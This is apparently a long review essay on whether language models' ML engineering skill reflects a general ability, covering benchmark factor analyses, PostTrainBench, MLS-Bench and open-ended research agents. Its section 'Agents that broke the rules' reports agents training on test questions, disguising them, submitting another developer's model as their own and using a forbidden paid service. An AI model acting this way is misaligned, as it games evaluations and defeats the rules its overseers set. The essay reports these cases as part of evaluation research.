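Most studies of how models' scores correlate across benchmarks find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a dominant factor in a large public collection of results, although Kearns regards it as a proxy for model size.

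*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful analysis of recent models. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before looking at the data. The analysis covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

| Study | What the tests covered | Share explained by one dimension | ML engineering tests |
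|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | General knowledge, school and competition mathematics, short programs, graduate science | 90% of total variance | None |
| Zhu | Professional work, tool use, terminal tasks, banking workflows, science, broad knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions | 79% of total variance; 74.5% of the variance that tests share | None |
| Epoch AI, component analysis | Science, mathematics, software engineering, games, computer use, video and others | About half of total variance | WeirdML |

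The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. Zhu's rule keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor usually would in random data of the same size. The first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 average tests, far above its threshold of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. This is strong evidence for one large factor, but with only 96 configurations the rule could easily miss a small second one.

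Even if there is a general factor, a model can be good at some tasks and bad at others. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a memory game in which they search boxes for hidden tokens. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.989 when it also received a text description, although the text added no new information. We can therefore infer little from a high general score about kinds of task that the benchmarks leave out, and two of the three analyses in the table leave out ML engineering.

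### The exception: WeirdML

The component analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes WeirdML, which has 17 small ML problems on unusual data. In one, a model has to train a classifier that recognises a shape from 512 points, many of which are noise. In another, it has to predict the results of beginners' chess games from their moves, after learning from only 1,000 games. Others involve reassembling a shuffled image and recognising digits when only 26 examples have labels.

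The language model writes a program that can run for up to two minutes on a single graphics processor. The model then receives the program's output and its accuracy on the test set, and can submit four more versions. The best of the five counts. The designer chose problems on which applying a standard recipe without thinking about the data leads to a low score, and kept most of them secret to limit contamination.

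WeirdML has a weight of 0.26 in Epoch AI's main component. GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, has the highest weight at 0.30, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains difficult mathematics problems, has 0.19. So scores on this ML test follow the general dimension about as closely as scores in science and mathematics do. This counts against the view that ML engineering is a separate skill that varies independently of other abilities.

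But it is only one test, and its problems are much smaller than Kaggle contests. Each comes with a precise description, example code and a metric, and a model can't spend a day managing experiments. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the results of the five most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

RE-Bench has appeared in a forecasting study but not in any of these factor analyses. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted RE-Bench scores from Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two models' answers. The study fitted an S-shaped curve to the RE-Bench results of eight models. It had tested the general approach on 38 models, but with six question-answering benchmarks rather than ML engineering tasks. The forecast therefore assumed that ML engineering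 scores rise with general ability, and eight models are too few to test that assumption well.

The time horizons that Kwa and colleagues estimated, partly from RE-Bench tasks, rest on a similar assumption. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes their method as a form of item-response theory, in which the chance of success depends on how a model's ability compares with a task's difficulty. Putting ML engineering and other software tasks on one scale doesn't show that they need the same ability.

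### Tests that come apart

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker relationships. Models' scores on tests of knowledge, school mathematics and writing short programs all correlated weakly with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real faults in software. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on the knowledge test, but their SWE-bench Verified scores differed by as much as 30 points.

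The narrow range of scores probably explains part of this apparent conflict with the studies that find a dominant factor. If a test has a loading of 0.8, general ability contributes a standard deviation of 0.8 to its scores and the specific part contributes 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a group of similar models whose general ability varies only a quarter as much, general ability contributes 0.2, while the specific part still contributes 0.6. The correlation between test and ability then falls from 0.8 to 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.32, even though the test depends on general ability as much as before.

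The same problem affects any comparison of the best current models, which tend to have similar general scores. A weak correlation between general and ML engineering scores among these models is poor evidence that ML engineering is a separate skill.

The two sets of scores in APTBench also come from different stages of training. Qin and colleagues took the knowledge, programming and mathematics scores from base models, which have had only pretraining. They took the software scores from versions of the same models after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or specialist. Two developers can start with equally knowledgeable models and put very different amounts of effort into agent skills. The 30-point difference shows that we can't use scores on a knowledge test to predict how well a finished agent will work. But all six models had plenty of knowledge,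 so the difference doesn't show that an agent could work without it.

Krakauer found signs that the general factor was weakening. On four tests, its share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. By then, developers had begun to train some models to reason at length, which helps more with mathematics than with recalling facts. But the later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

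Zhu also looked for separation by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks based on paid or practical work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a small improvement but larger than chance would readily explain with the best-fitting statistical methods. The average predicted better than the three factors with methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data worse.

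Zhu's four work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under the rule fixed in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the terminal tasks grouped with professional work, while scientific coding grouped mainly with science questions. ML engineering resembles both terminal work and scientific coding, so it is hard to guess which group it would have joined. These results fit the technical-core hypothesis a little better than they fit the hypothesis of a single ability, but they aren't direct evidence about research judgement, because none of the twelve tests involves running a research project.

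### A correlation of 0.8 from four models

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares a test of AI research directly with a general index. Its tasks come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each responding to some pattern in the text. An agent receives a concept, such as text written in Portuguese, and must find which of 131,072 features best represents it.

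To do this, the agent writes short passages and checks which features respond. A program then scores the chosen feature on how strongly it responds to the concept, how well it separates the concept from similar things, and whether strengthening it makes the model produce the concept. Tan and colleagues tested ten agents on 20 such tasks. They also had comparable scores for four of the agents' underlying models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several general benchmarks.

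| Model | General index | Rank | SAEScientist-Bench | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 1 | 65.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 2 | 62.93 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 3 | 57.28 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 4 | 59.57 | 3 | 1 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of models. Here D is 2 and n is 4, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

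With only four models, a correlation this high can arise by chance, although Tan and colleagues call it strong. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways. One order matches the general index exactly and gives a correlation of 1, and three others swap one pair of neighbours and give 0.8. If benchmark scores were unrelated to general ability, the correlation would be 0.8 or higher in 4 of the 24 orders, or one time in six. With ten models, this would happen less than once in a hundred times.

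Of the score's three parts, the one that measures separating the concept from similar things correlates perfectly with the index, while the other two each correlate with it at only 0.4. Any one part has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the index perfectly by luck, but the chance that at least one of the three does could be as high as 1 in 8.

The agents also ran in different coding tools, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and the other three in Cursor. Sol is the model that ranked lower than its general score would predict. If Codex lowered its score by a little over two points, running all four in the same tool would have produced a perfect correlation.

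The agents' experiments are better evidence than the correlation of 0.8 that some AI research draws on broad knowledge. To find the feature for Portuguese, several agents wrote a passage in Portuguese and translated it into Spanish or Galician, so that they could reject features that respond to related languages. On a task about medical symptoms, one agent wrote a realistic case history and a patient description with no symptoms in it. These experiments require knowledge from outside computing. People could supply such texts to a confined system, but they would also have to think of the right comparisons, which is a large part of the research. However, these tasks involve examining a model, not building one.

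### Why unrelated skills can rise together

Even a correlation across hundreds of models could arise without any common ability. Phone cameras and batteries have both improved over the years, so a phone with a good camera usually has a good battery too, even though neither part depends on the other.

Newer language models tend to be more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and that models released so many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

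Release date doesn't seem to fully explain why benchmark scores correlate. In Zhu's data, a linear trend in release date accounted for 48% of the variation in the main factor. If two tests each followed the date that closely and had nothing else in common, they would correlate at about 0.48, well below the actual average of 0.79. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a small rise.

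Pimpale and colleagues also found that general measures predict benchmark scores better than release dates do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.068 when they used the main component of a model's other scores and 0.146 when they used its release date. But models released at the same time can differ in size and training compute, and more of either tends to improve many skills at once. This problem led Kearns to model size separately from capabilities.

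Developers' choices may also explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability governs many tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on each skill separately but tend to work on many at once. Scores would rise together under either explanation. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent one in a second component of the scores, which gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work and a negative weight to difficult mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. If a single ability governed everything, that effort should have made Claude equally good at mathematics.

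Deliberate training of this kind can also weaken a correlation. MLExpert, for example, would probably score unusually high on MLE-bench Lite for its general ability. Scaffolds can weaken a correlation too, because they help some models more than others. In *Agentic WeirdML*, the same scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score by 11.5 points and GPT-5.5's by only 3.3. A study of ML engineering and general ability would therefore need many models of similar age, all in the same scaffold, but few such data exist.

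### A common factor is not a requirement

Even if such a study found a correlation of 0.9, it wouldn't show that ML engineering requires broad competence, because a factor describes how models differ from one another, not what a task requires. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical factor from a single capacity that causes good performance, and notes that psychologists have long disputed whether the factor is evidence of such a capacity in people.

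The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one alternative in 1916, that each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. If there were 100 unrelated, equally important abilities and each test used a random 60, two tests would share 36 on average (60% of 60). Their scores would then correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even without a general ability.

The difference matters for confinement. If Thomson's account fits language models, developers could in principle build a system with the 60 abilities that ML engineering uses and leave out the other 40. The system would still share many abilities with a good lawyer or historian, but it could lack some that are needed for persuasion or political strategy. If a single capacity lies behind all the scores, developers couldn't improve a system's ML engineering without also improving its other abilities. Factor analysis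 can't easily distinguish these cases, because both produce positive correlations and a large first factor.

The studies also tested almost exclusively models trained on broad text, so the data contain few, if any, systems that can do ML and little else. A chess program would score at the bottom of a general index but beat every language model at chess. A study that left out such programs could make chess skill look like a product of general ability. The present studies include no comparable specialist in ML engineering because nobody has yet built a good one.

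## Tuning a system, inventing a method and training a general model

Designing AI can mean tuning a model for one purpose, inventing a method that works in many settings, or training a model that handles whatever its users ask. A single score for ML engineering can hide large differences between these jobs. The technical-core hypothesis predicts that agents will do best when they are given a fixed target and worse the more they have to decide. PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench, both from 2026, separate the jobs well enough for a rough check of this prediction.

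### Ten hours to train a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents do all of post-training. An agent receives a small base model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single powerful graphics processor. It gets no starter code, training data or settings. Pairing each of the four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of the seven tests gives 28 tasks. The tests cover school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate science (GPQA), short Python programs (HumanEval), function calling (BFCL), creative writing (ArenaHard-Writing) and medical conversations (HealthBench-Easy). Function calling means writing the exact command that makes another program do something, such as look up a flight.

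Agents may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring script or submit a different model. Unlike agents on MLE-bench, they may run the target test whenever they like. An agent can therefore pick the best version of its model using the same questions used for its final result.

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent first tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. The agent then searched the web for programming exercises with solutions and wrote a program for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It also wrote a filter to discard any exercise that defined a function with the same name as one in HumanEval.

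The agent then tried to train on too much data: 203,178 examples, with two passes through them. After almost six hours the run was 38% complete and needed nine more, and it timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, increased the number it processed at once, and finished a training run. The new model wouldn't load because the scoring software expected a settings file for images, which Gemma 3 also handles. The agent downloaded the missing file, and the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last round of training, with 30,000 examples and two passes, raised this to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in language model fees.

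The first agents on MLE-bench also rarely considered how long their code would take to run. Here, the agent could have found the problem with a few minutes of training and some arithmetic. It recovered competently, using knowledge of data sets, memory limits and file formats, all of which falls within computing. In the published record, the agent never considered a method other than imitation.

### What the 23.2% consists of

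The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and their developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%.

These are weighted averages. Each test's weight is proportional to 1/(official score − untrained score), so closing the whole gap between those two scores adds the same amount to the total on any test. The gap is 83.5 points in function calling, which has a weight of 0.0746, and 27.5 points in competition mathematics, which has a weight of 0.2265, so closing either gap adds about 6.2 points. The totals therefore show the average share of the gap that an agent closed. For Opus 4.6, this was (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%. Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap in function calling and only 12% in competition mathematics.

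Part of this improvement was fairly superficial. The untrained models scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would earn 25%, largely because they often failed to answer in the required form. When Rank and colleagues showed these models a few worked examples, the average rose to 18.1% without any training. They expected agents to reach about 30% mainly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. To go further, they thought agents would probably need reinforcement learning, a stronger model to learn from, or new methods.

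### Specialists are easier to build than generalists

On a few individual tests, models trained by agents outscored the developers' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official model, and Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, compared with 31%.

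Developers and agents each had an advantage in this comparison. Developers can use thousands of processor hours and teams of experts for post-training, while the agents had ten hours. But the agents only had to raise one score, which they could check as they went, while the developers wanted models that could chat, reason, write code, use many languages and behave safely. Rank and colleagues expect the agents' models to be less general as a result. The function-calling result is also in some doubt, because the data set's public copy labels its test questions as training data and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them. Runs caught doing this receive the untrained model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed the check.

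An agent tuning a model for one target can judge every decision by the score on that target. If an extra set of programming exercises raises the HumanEval score, the agent keeps it. In a general model, different skills share limited parameters and training time, and data that help with code may hurt medical advice. Whoever trains the model has to decide how much of one skill to give up for the other.

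Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, measured this more directly. In some runs an agent had ten hours to train a model for one test, and in others it had 20 hours to train a single model for six tests. Some agents worked freely, as in PostTrainBench, while others used the group's own method, SRO, in which the agent first writes a list of options for the data, the mixture and the training settings. A language model then proposes combinations from the list, and a statistical model of past results picks which one to try.

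Three of the tests (GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval) appear in both kinds of run. The table gives the average over those three.

| Base model | Agent's language model | Method | Three separate specialists | One model for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Free | 43.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SRO | 55.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.4 | Free | 38.7 | 15.8 |
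| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.4 | SRO | 51.9 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Free | 59.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SRO | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | Free | 47.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | SRO | 66.6 | 58.2 |

The joint model did worse in all eight comparisons, though in one the gap was less than a point. Some of the loss must come from the joint model having less time per test. On all six tests, free agents using the PostTrainBench set-up scored between 9.1 and 40.8, and SRO scored between 41.1 and 53.8. The official models, which are generalists, scored 59.7 and 69.5.

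SRO's results also suggest that a language model's knowledge matters more in writing a list of options than in choosing from it. With the larger base model and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choosing combinations from the list at random lowered the six-test score only from 53.8 to 50.2, while removing the list and its ready-made training workflow lowered it to 40.3. Choosing among listed options seems to take little knowledge, as the AutoML programs showed. But people wrote the workflow, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the list's.

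The weakness at general post-training matters less for the confinement proposal, which requires only specialists. PostTrainBench resembles the job a confined builder would do, but here too, someone else has already defined success. Even Liu and colleagues' joint task is a fixed list of six tests, whereas users of a real assistant ask for things no test covers.

### Agents that broke the rules

Some agents broke the rules even though the task was bounded and its rules were written down. Some trained on test questions, and some disguised those questions as new examples. One submitted a developer's finished model as its own work. Another used a paid service to generate training data several hours after noting that the instructions forbade it. Rank and colleagues audited the runs with a language model, which raised 23 flags across five agents in a later batch.

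Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, since a better agent can find more ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the leaderboard and had no flags, so the link is far from settled. Either way, confining an agent requires limits that the software enforces, because agents sometimes ignored limits given only as instructions.

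### The scores by November 2026

Agents improved quickly. The best agent in the ICML version of *PostTrainBench* scored 27.9%. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 36.2% and reported 39.0% for its own scaffold, also called TrainExplorer, running on GLM-5.2. The 39.0% score closes 72% of the gap to the official models, twice the share that Opus 4.6 closed in March.

| Target test | Untrained models | Opus 4.6, March | TrainExplorer, November | Developers' own models |
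|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| HealthBench-Easy (medicine) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
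| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Agents remain furthest from the official scores in competition mathematics and creative writing. Teaching a model the right format helps little in either, because competition mathematics rewards long reasoning and creative writing has no single right answer.

TrainExplorer adds a procedure to the language model. A planning agent searches a library of more than 300 papers on training and draws up candidate strategies. Other agents then change one component at a time, such as the data or the training method, and compare the result with the version it came from. With plain Claude Code, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7%, so the procedure added about seven points. On the smallest base model alone, the full procedure scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning and 34.2% without the one-change rule. These three scores aren't comparable with the averages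 over four base models.

Training the agent itself also works. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same model as MLExpert, on 324 recorded post-training sessions by stronger models. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. A good part of the gain came from reliability. The agent completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks before this training, and in all 28 afterwards.

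Gao and colleagues used a weaker processor than the official benchmark uses, gave every agent a scaffold with written guidance, and downloaded useful data sets in advance. In this set-up GLM-5.2 scored 29.5, about two points less than in *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, so small differences between the two studies' scores mean little. Gao and colleagues' model remained weak at competition mathematics, partly because the recorded sessions on hard mathematics had rarely produced any improvement, so few passed the filter for good examples.

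They also found that some agents let a larger language model write the training answers, which the rules allow if that model runs locally. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the highest scorer in their set-up at 36.4, did so in ten runs, six of them on medicine or writing. Copying a better model is a sensible engineering choice, but it makes it harder to tell from the scores whether an agent could have produced good answers without one.

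All of these results concern small models. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can improve a larger one, GLM-4.7-Flash, at software tasks. An expert-built training recipe raised the model's score by 0.155 from a baseline of 0.384. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each raised it by 0.13 to 0.15, and none of their results differed significantly from the experts', although a test of 173 tasks could easily miss a modest difference. Still, the best agents of late 2026 can roughly match expert post-training on a narrow target, even with this larger model.

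### Agents rarely change their strategy

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. It distinguishes a strategy (the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of stages) from its execution, which includes bug fixes, data formatting and settings such as the learning rate. For example, if an agent scores 50 when its chosen strategy could have reached 60 and the best possible score is 80, then 10 points of the shortfall come from execution and 20 from strategy.

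The agents executed well but almost never changed strategy. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, 74 (2.1%) involved a change. Their initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began with supervised fine-tuning of all the model's parameters, and Codex usually adjusted only a small set, whatever the target test. Even on competition mathematics, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than 10.6% of pairs.

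To find out why, Lim and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of notes on training software, and a second agent that diagnosed its models and suggested improvements. Across three tests, these additions raised the share of the gap it closed from 48.6% to 75.1%. Opus 4.6 followed all 22 of the suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the second agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and the journal showed that fine-tuning had stopped helping, but Opus 4.6 never ran the reinforcement learning program it had written.

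When a person told the agent to switch partway through, it carried out the new strategy without difficulty. It did better by up to 17.4 points than when it continued on its own from the same point, and it improved on all three tests. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents do not decide on their own to reopen a choice they have already made, which is a failure of research judgement.

The conclusion slightly understates what better execution can do, since the journal, notes and advice raised scores a great deal while the strategy stayed the same. Lim and colleagues ran these experiments with Opus 4.6 because newer models gave erratic results or trained on test data, and those newer models may reconsider their strategy more often. The habit of keeping the same strategy also varies with the scaffold. *TrainExplorer* reports changes of strategy in 37.5% of consecutive runs with its own scaffold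 and 9.5% with Claude Code, using the same language model in both.

### How MLS-Bench isolates a method

An agent can do very well on PostTrainBench by applying known methods carefully. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure whether agents can invent new ones. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas, including language models, robotics, climate prediction and privacy. In each task, the agent has to produce a better version of one component, such as an optimiser, the rule that turns a measured error into changes to a model's parameters.

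Many things besides a better method can raise a score, and the benchmark's designers closed off as many of them as they could.

- **Restricted edits.** The agent can change only the code for the component under study. In an optimiser task it may redesign the update rule and its learning-rate schedule, but it can't train for longer. The editable part is just large enough to express every strong published method for the problem.
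- **Frozen evaluation.** The scoring code is out of reach, and every method trains under the same conditions.
- **A cap on size.** In tasks that involve a model's structure, a program counts the trainable parameters and rejects a submission with too many. Without this check, some agents simply built bigger models, and a few of those beat the best human method.
- **Strong human baselines.** Each task includes at least three human methods, among them the best that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. The agent sees their full code. If a published method doesn't achieve its published performance inside the task, the designers revise or reject the task.
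- **Several settings.** At least three data sets, environments or model sizes test whether the method works beyond the case that inspired it.

Some methods help small models and fail on large ones, but testing everything at full size would cost too much. Lyu and colleagues reduce the scale only where the smaller test ranks the human-designed methods in the same order as the published results. This is a reasonable safeguard for known methods, though a new one could behave differently at a larger scale.

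### Scoring a method across settings

To compare tasks with different units, Lyu and colleagues give the worst human baseline a score of 0 and the best a score of 0.5. For a measure with an upper limit, such as accuracy, the score for a result x is

((x − worst)/(limit − worst))^γ

where γ is the exponent that makes the best baseline come out at 0.5. Suppose the worst baseline is 50% accurate, the best is 90% and the limit is 100%. Then γ is log 0.5/log 0.8, or about 3.1. A method with 70% accuracy scores only 0.06, although it is halfway from the worst baseline to the best, while one with 95% scores 0.72. The formula gives most of the credit for progress near or beyond the best human result.

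The task score is the geometric mean of a method's scores in K settings, which is the Kth root of their product. Suppose one method scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in three settings, and another scores 0.4 in all three. The first has a higher ordinary average (0.43 against 0.40) but a lower geometric mean (0.33 against 0.40). A benchmark for general methods needs to rank the second method higher, because a method that works in two settings and fails in the third is closer to a piece of tuning than a general method.

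### Tuning is easier than invention, at least for weaker models

Each agent had up to 20 actions and three tests. The best human method for each task scored an average of 42.6 across tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. This average is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest with 36.0, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9, and three other models scored between 23.2 and 27.8. Opus 4.6 scored only 28.1 on its first attempt, so the further tests helped.

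The human figure is a demanding standard because it represents the best work of many research groups over years, and no individual researcher attempted the tasks under the same limits. But the agents could read all of that work, and resubmitting the best human code unchanged would in principle have earned about 42.6. The agents' attempts at something new usually performed worse than that code.

The averages also hide some successes. At least one of the five agents beat the human average in optimisation and theory, robotics, deep learning and, by a tenth of a point, language models. All five models date from early 2026 or before. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) reports that its best agent slightly improved on Kermut, the top-ranked method on a public leaderboard for predictions about proteins. The agent started from Kermut's code, so the improvement may have come from tuning, a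 new idea or both.

Lyu and colleagues compared tuning with invention by changing the instructions. In one version they asked the agent for a new method, and in the other they asked it to optimise performance by any engineering means. The weaker models did better when asked to optimise, especially after several rounds. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same either way. The researchers write in the paper's summary that tuning is easier for current agents than invention, but this experiment supports the claim only for the weaker models.

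Two other findings support this. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and agents usually gave no reason why they should help. The researchers also calculated an average of the human methods' scores for each submission, weighting each score by how closely the submission's code resembled that method. If a submission is three times as similar to a method that scores 0.5 as to one that scores 0.1, the average is 0.4. Agents whose code resembled stronger methods tended to score higher, and the pattern was clearest for the three weakest models. Human researchers recombine existing ideas too, so recombination alone doesn't prove that an agent can't invent.

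### More search, more compute and more reading

Having too few attempts seems to explain only part of agents' failure to invent. On easier tasks, sampling many first proposals or allowing more rounds of experiments raised the best score, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep learning task, extra search never brought Gemini 3.1 Pro up to the best human method. Lyu and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search and further training of a smaller model, each with access to only two of the three settings. Scores held steady or rose in those two settings but fell in the hidden one, which is another case of overfitting.

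Another experiment gave agents more freedom in how they used compute. The normal rules for a task on training language models allow three full runs with a 345-million-parameter model. Lyu and colleagues turned the first two into a compute budget that the agent could divide among smaller models and shorter runs. They measured compute as N × D, the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so the budget was enough for 13 runs of a 51-million-parameter model on the same text. A good researcher would probably use small runs to eliminate bad ideas and save the large ones for the ideas that remain. Four of the five agents did worse than under the fixed rules. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. With just five tasks, the exact ranking of the agents is uncertain, but more freedom clearly didn't help most of them.

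Giving agents web search, detailed derivations from the papers behind the human methods, or textbook background did not help much either. The gains went mostly to stronger models and were no larger than those from a few more rounds of ordinary experiments. Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents have enough knowledge but struggle to turn it into hypotheses they can test.

### Broad competence or technical depth?

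Some of the shortfall in invention does look like missing technical depth. Practice on ML tasks improved MLExpert's MLS-Bench scores, and Gao and colleagues more than doubled a model's PostTrainBench score with a few hundred recorded sessions. Neither group taught its model general reasoning. The reading experiment doesn't rule this explanation out, because research skill is partly tacit. A student who has read every paper on optimisers may still have little sense of which small experiments predict the results of large ones.

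Missing subject knowledge may also contribute. When the best agent in each area is compared with the human methods, agents were furthest behind in AI for science (34.4 against 43.3), which covers proteins, molecules and weather, and furthest ahead in optimisation and theory (50.1 against 41.3). This would fit agents knowing computing better than chemistry, but the pattern is only suggestive because the deficits in time series and causal reasoning were nearly as large.

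Lack of depth can't easily explain what Lim and colleagues saw, because their agent had evidence that its strategy had stalled, advice to try another and a finished program for doing so. Staying with a failing plan would hurt any long project, such as a legal case or a building design, so the ability to reconsider looks like broad competence. But neither study tested agents outside ML. A researcher's sense of when to give up may come mostly from having watched hundreds of training runs, and if so, that sense is part of the technical skill.

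The success of TrainExplorer's procedure suggests that a confined builder does not need to have all of this judgement itself. People can write a rule that makes an agent consider other strategies, and known methods are enough for many specialised systems. On present evidence, a builder that tunes well but invents few methods could produce a good function-calling model, and perhaps a good weld detector. In the more ambitious versions of the proposal, the builder designs systems far beyond anything people have made, and it would probably need to invent methods as well.

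## What agents fail at in open-ended AI research

In MLS-Bench, agents must devise new methods, but the benchmark fixes which component they may change and how the result is scored. Researchers usually have to choose both themselves. Several studies from 2026 leave more of these choices to the agent and provide the most direct evidence so far about research judgement.

Open-ended work is hard to grade because no program can grade it. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, which Kirgis and colleagues consider a weak test. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

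### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central question of a paper that was not yet public, had an agent try to answer it, and asked the original researchers to grade the agent's paper as a conference submission. The agent could not have read the answer in training or found it on the web, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

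They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first was about whether people can control a language model's personality by changing its weights. If training makes a model more cheerful, subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a direction that represents cheerfulness. The agent had to find a way to produce such directions, check whether they are independent and can be combined, and test whether they affect a behaviour it had not trained.

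The second paper concerned networks such as TabPFN, which make predictions about rows in a table by reading labelled examples, without further training. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed harmlessly, such as in scale. The agent had no labels for the new data, and its method had to use a property specific to these networks.

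Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. They could delegate work to subagents, including one that reviewed the finished paper, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

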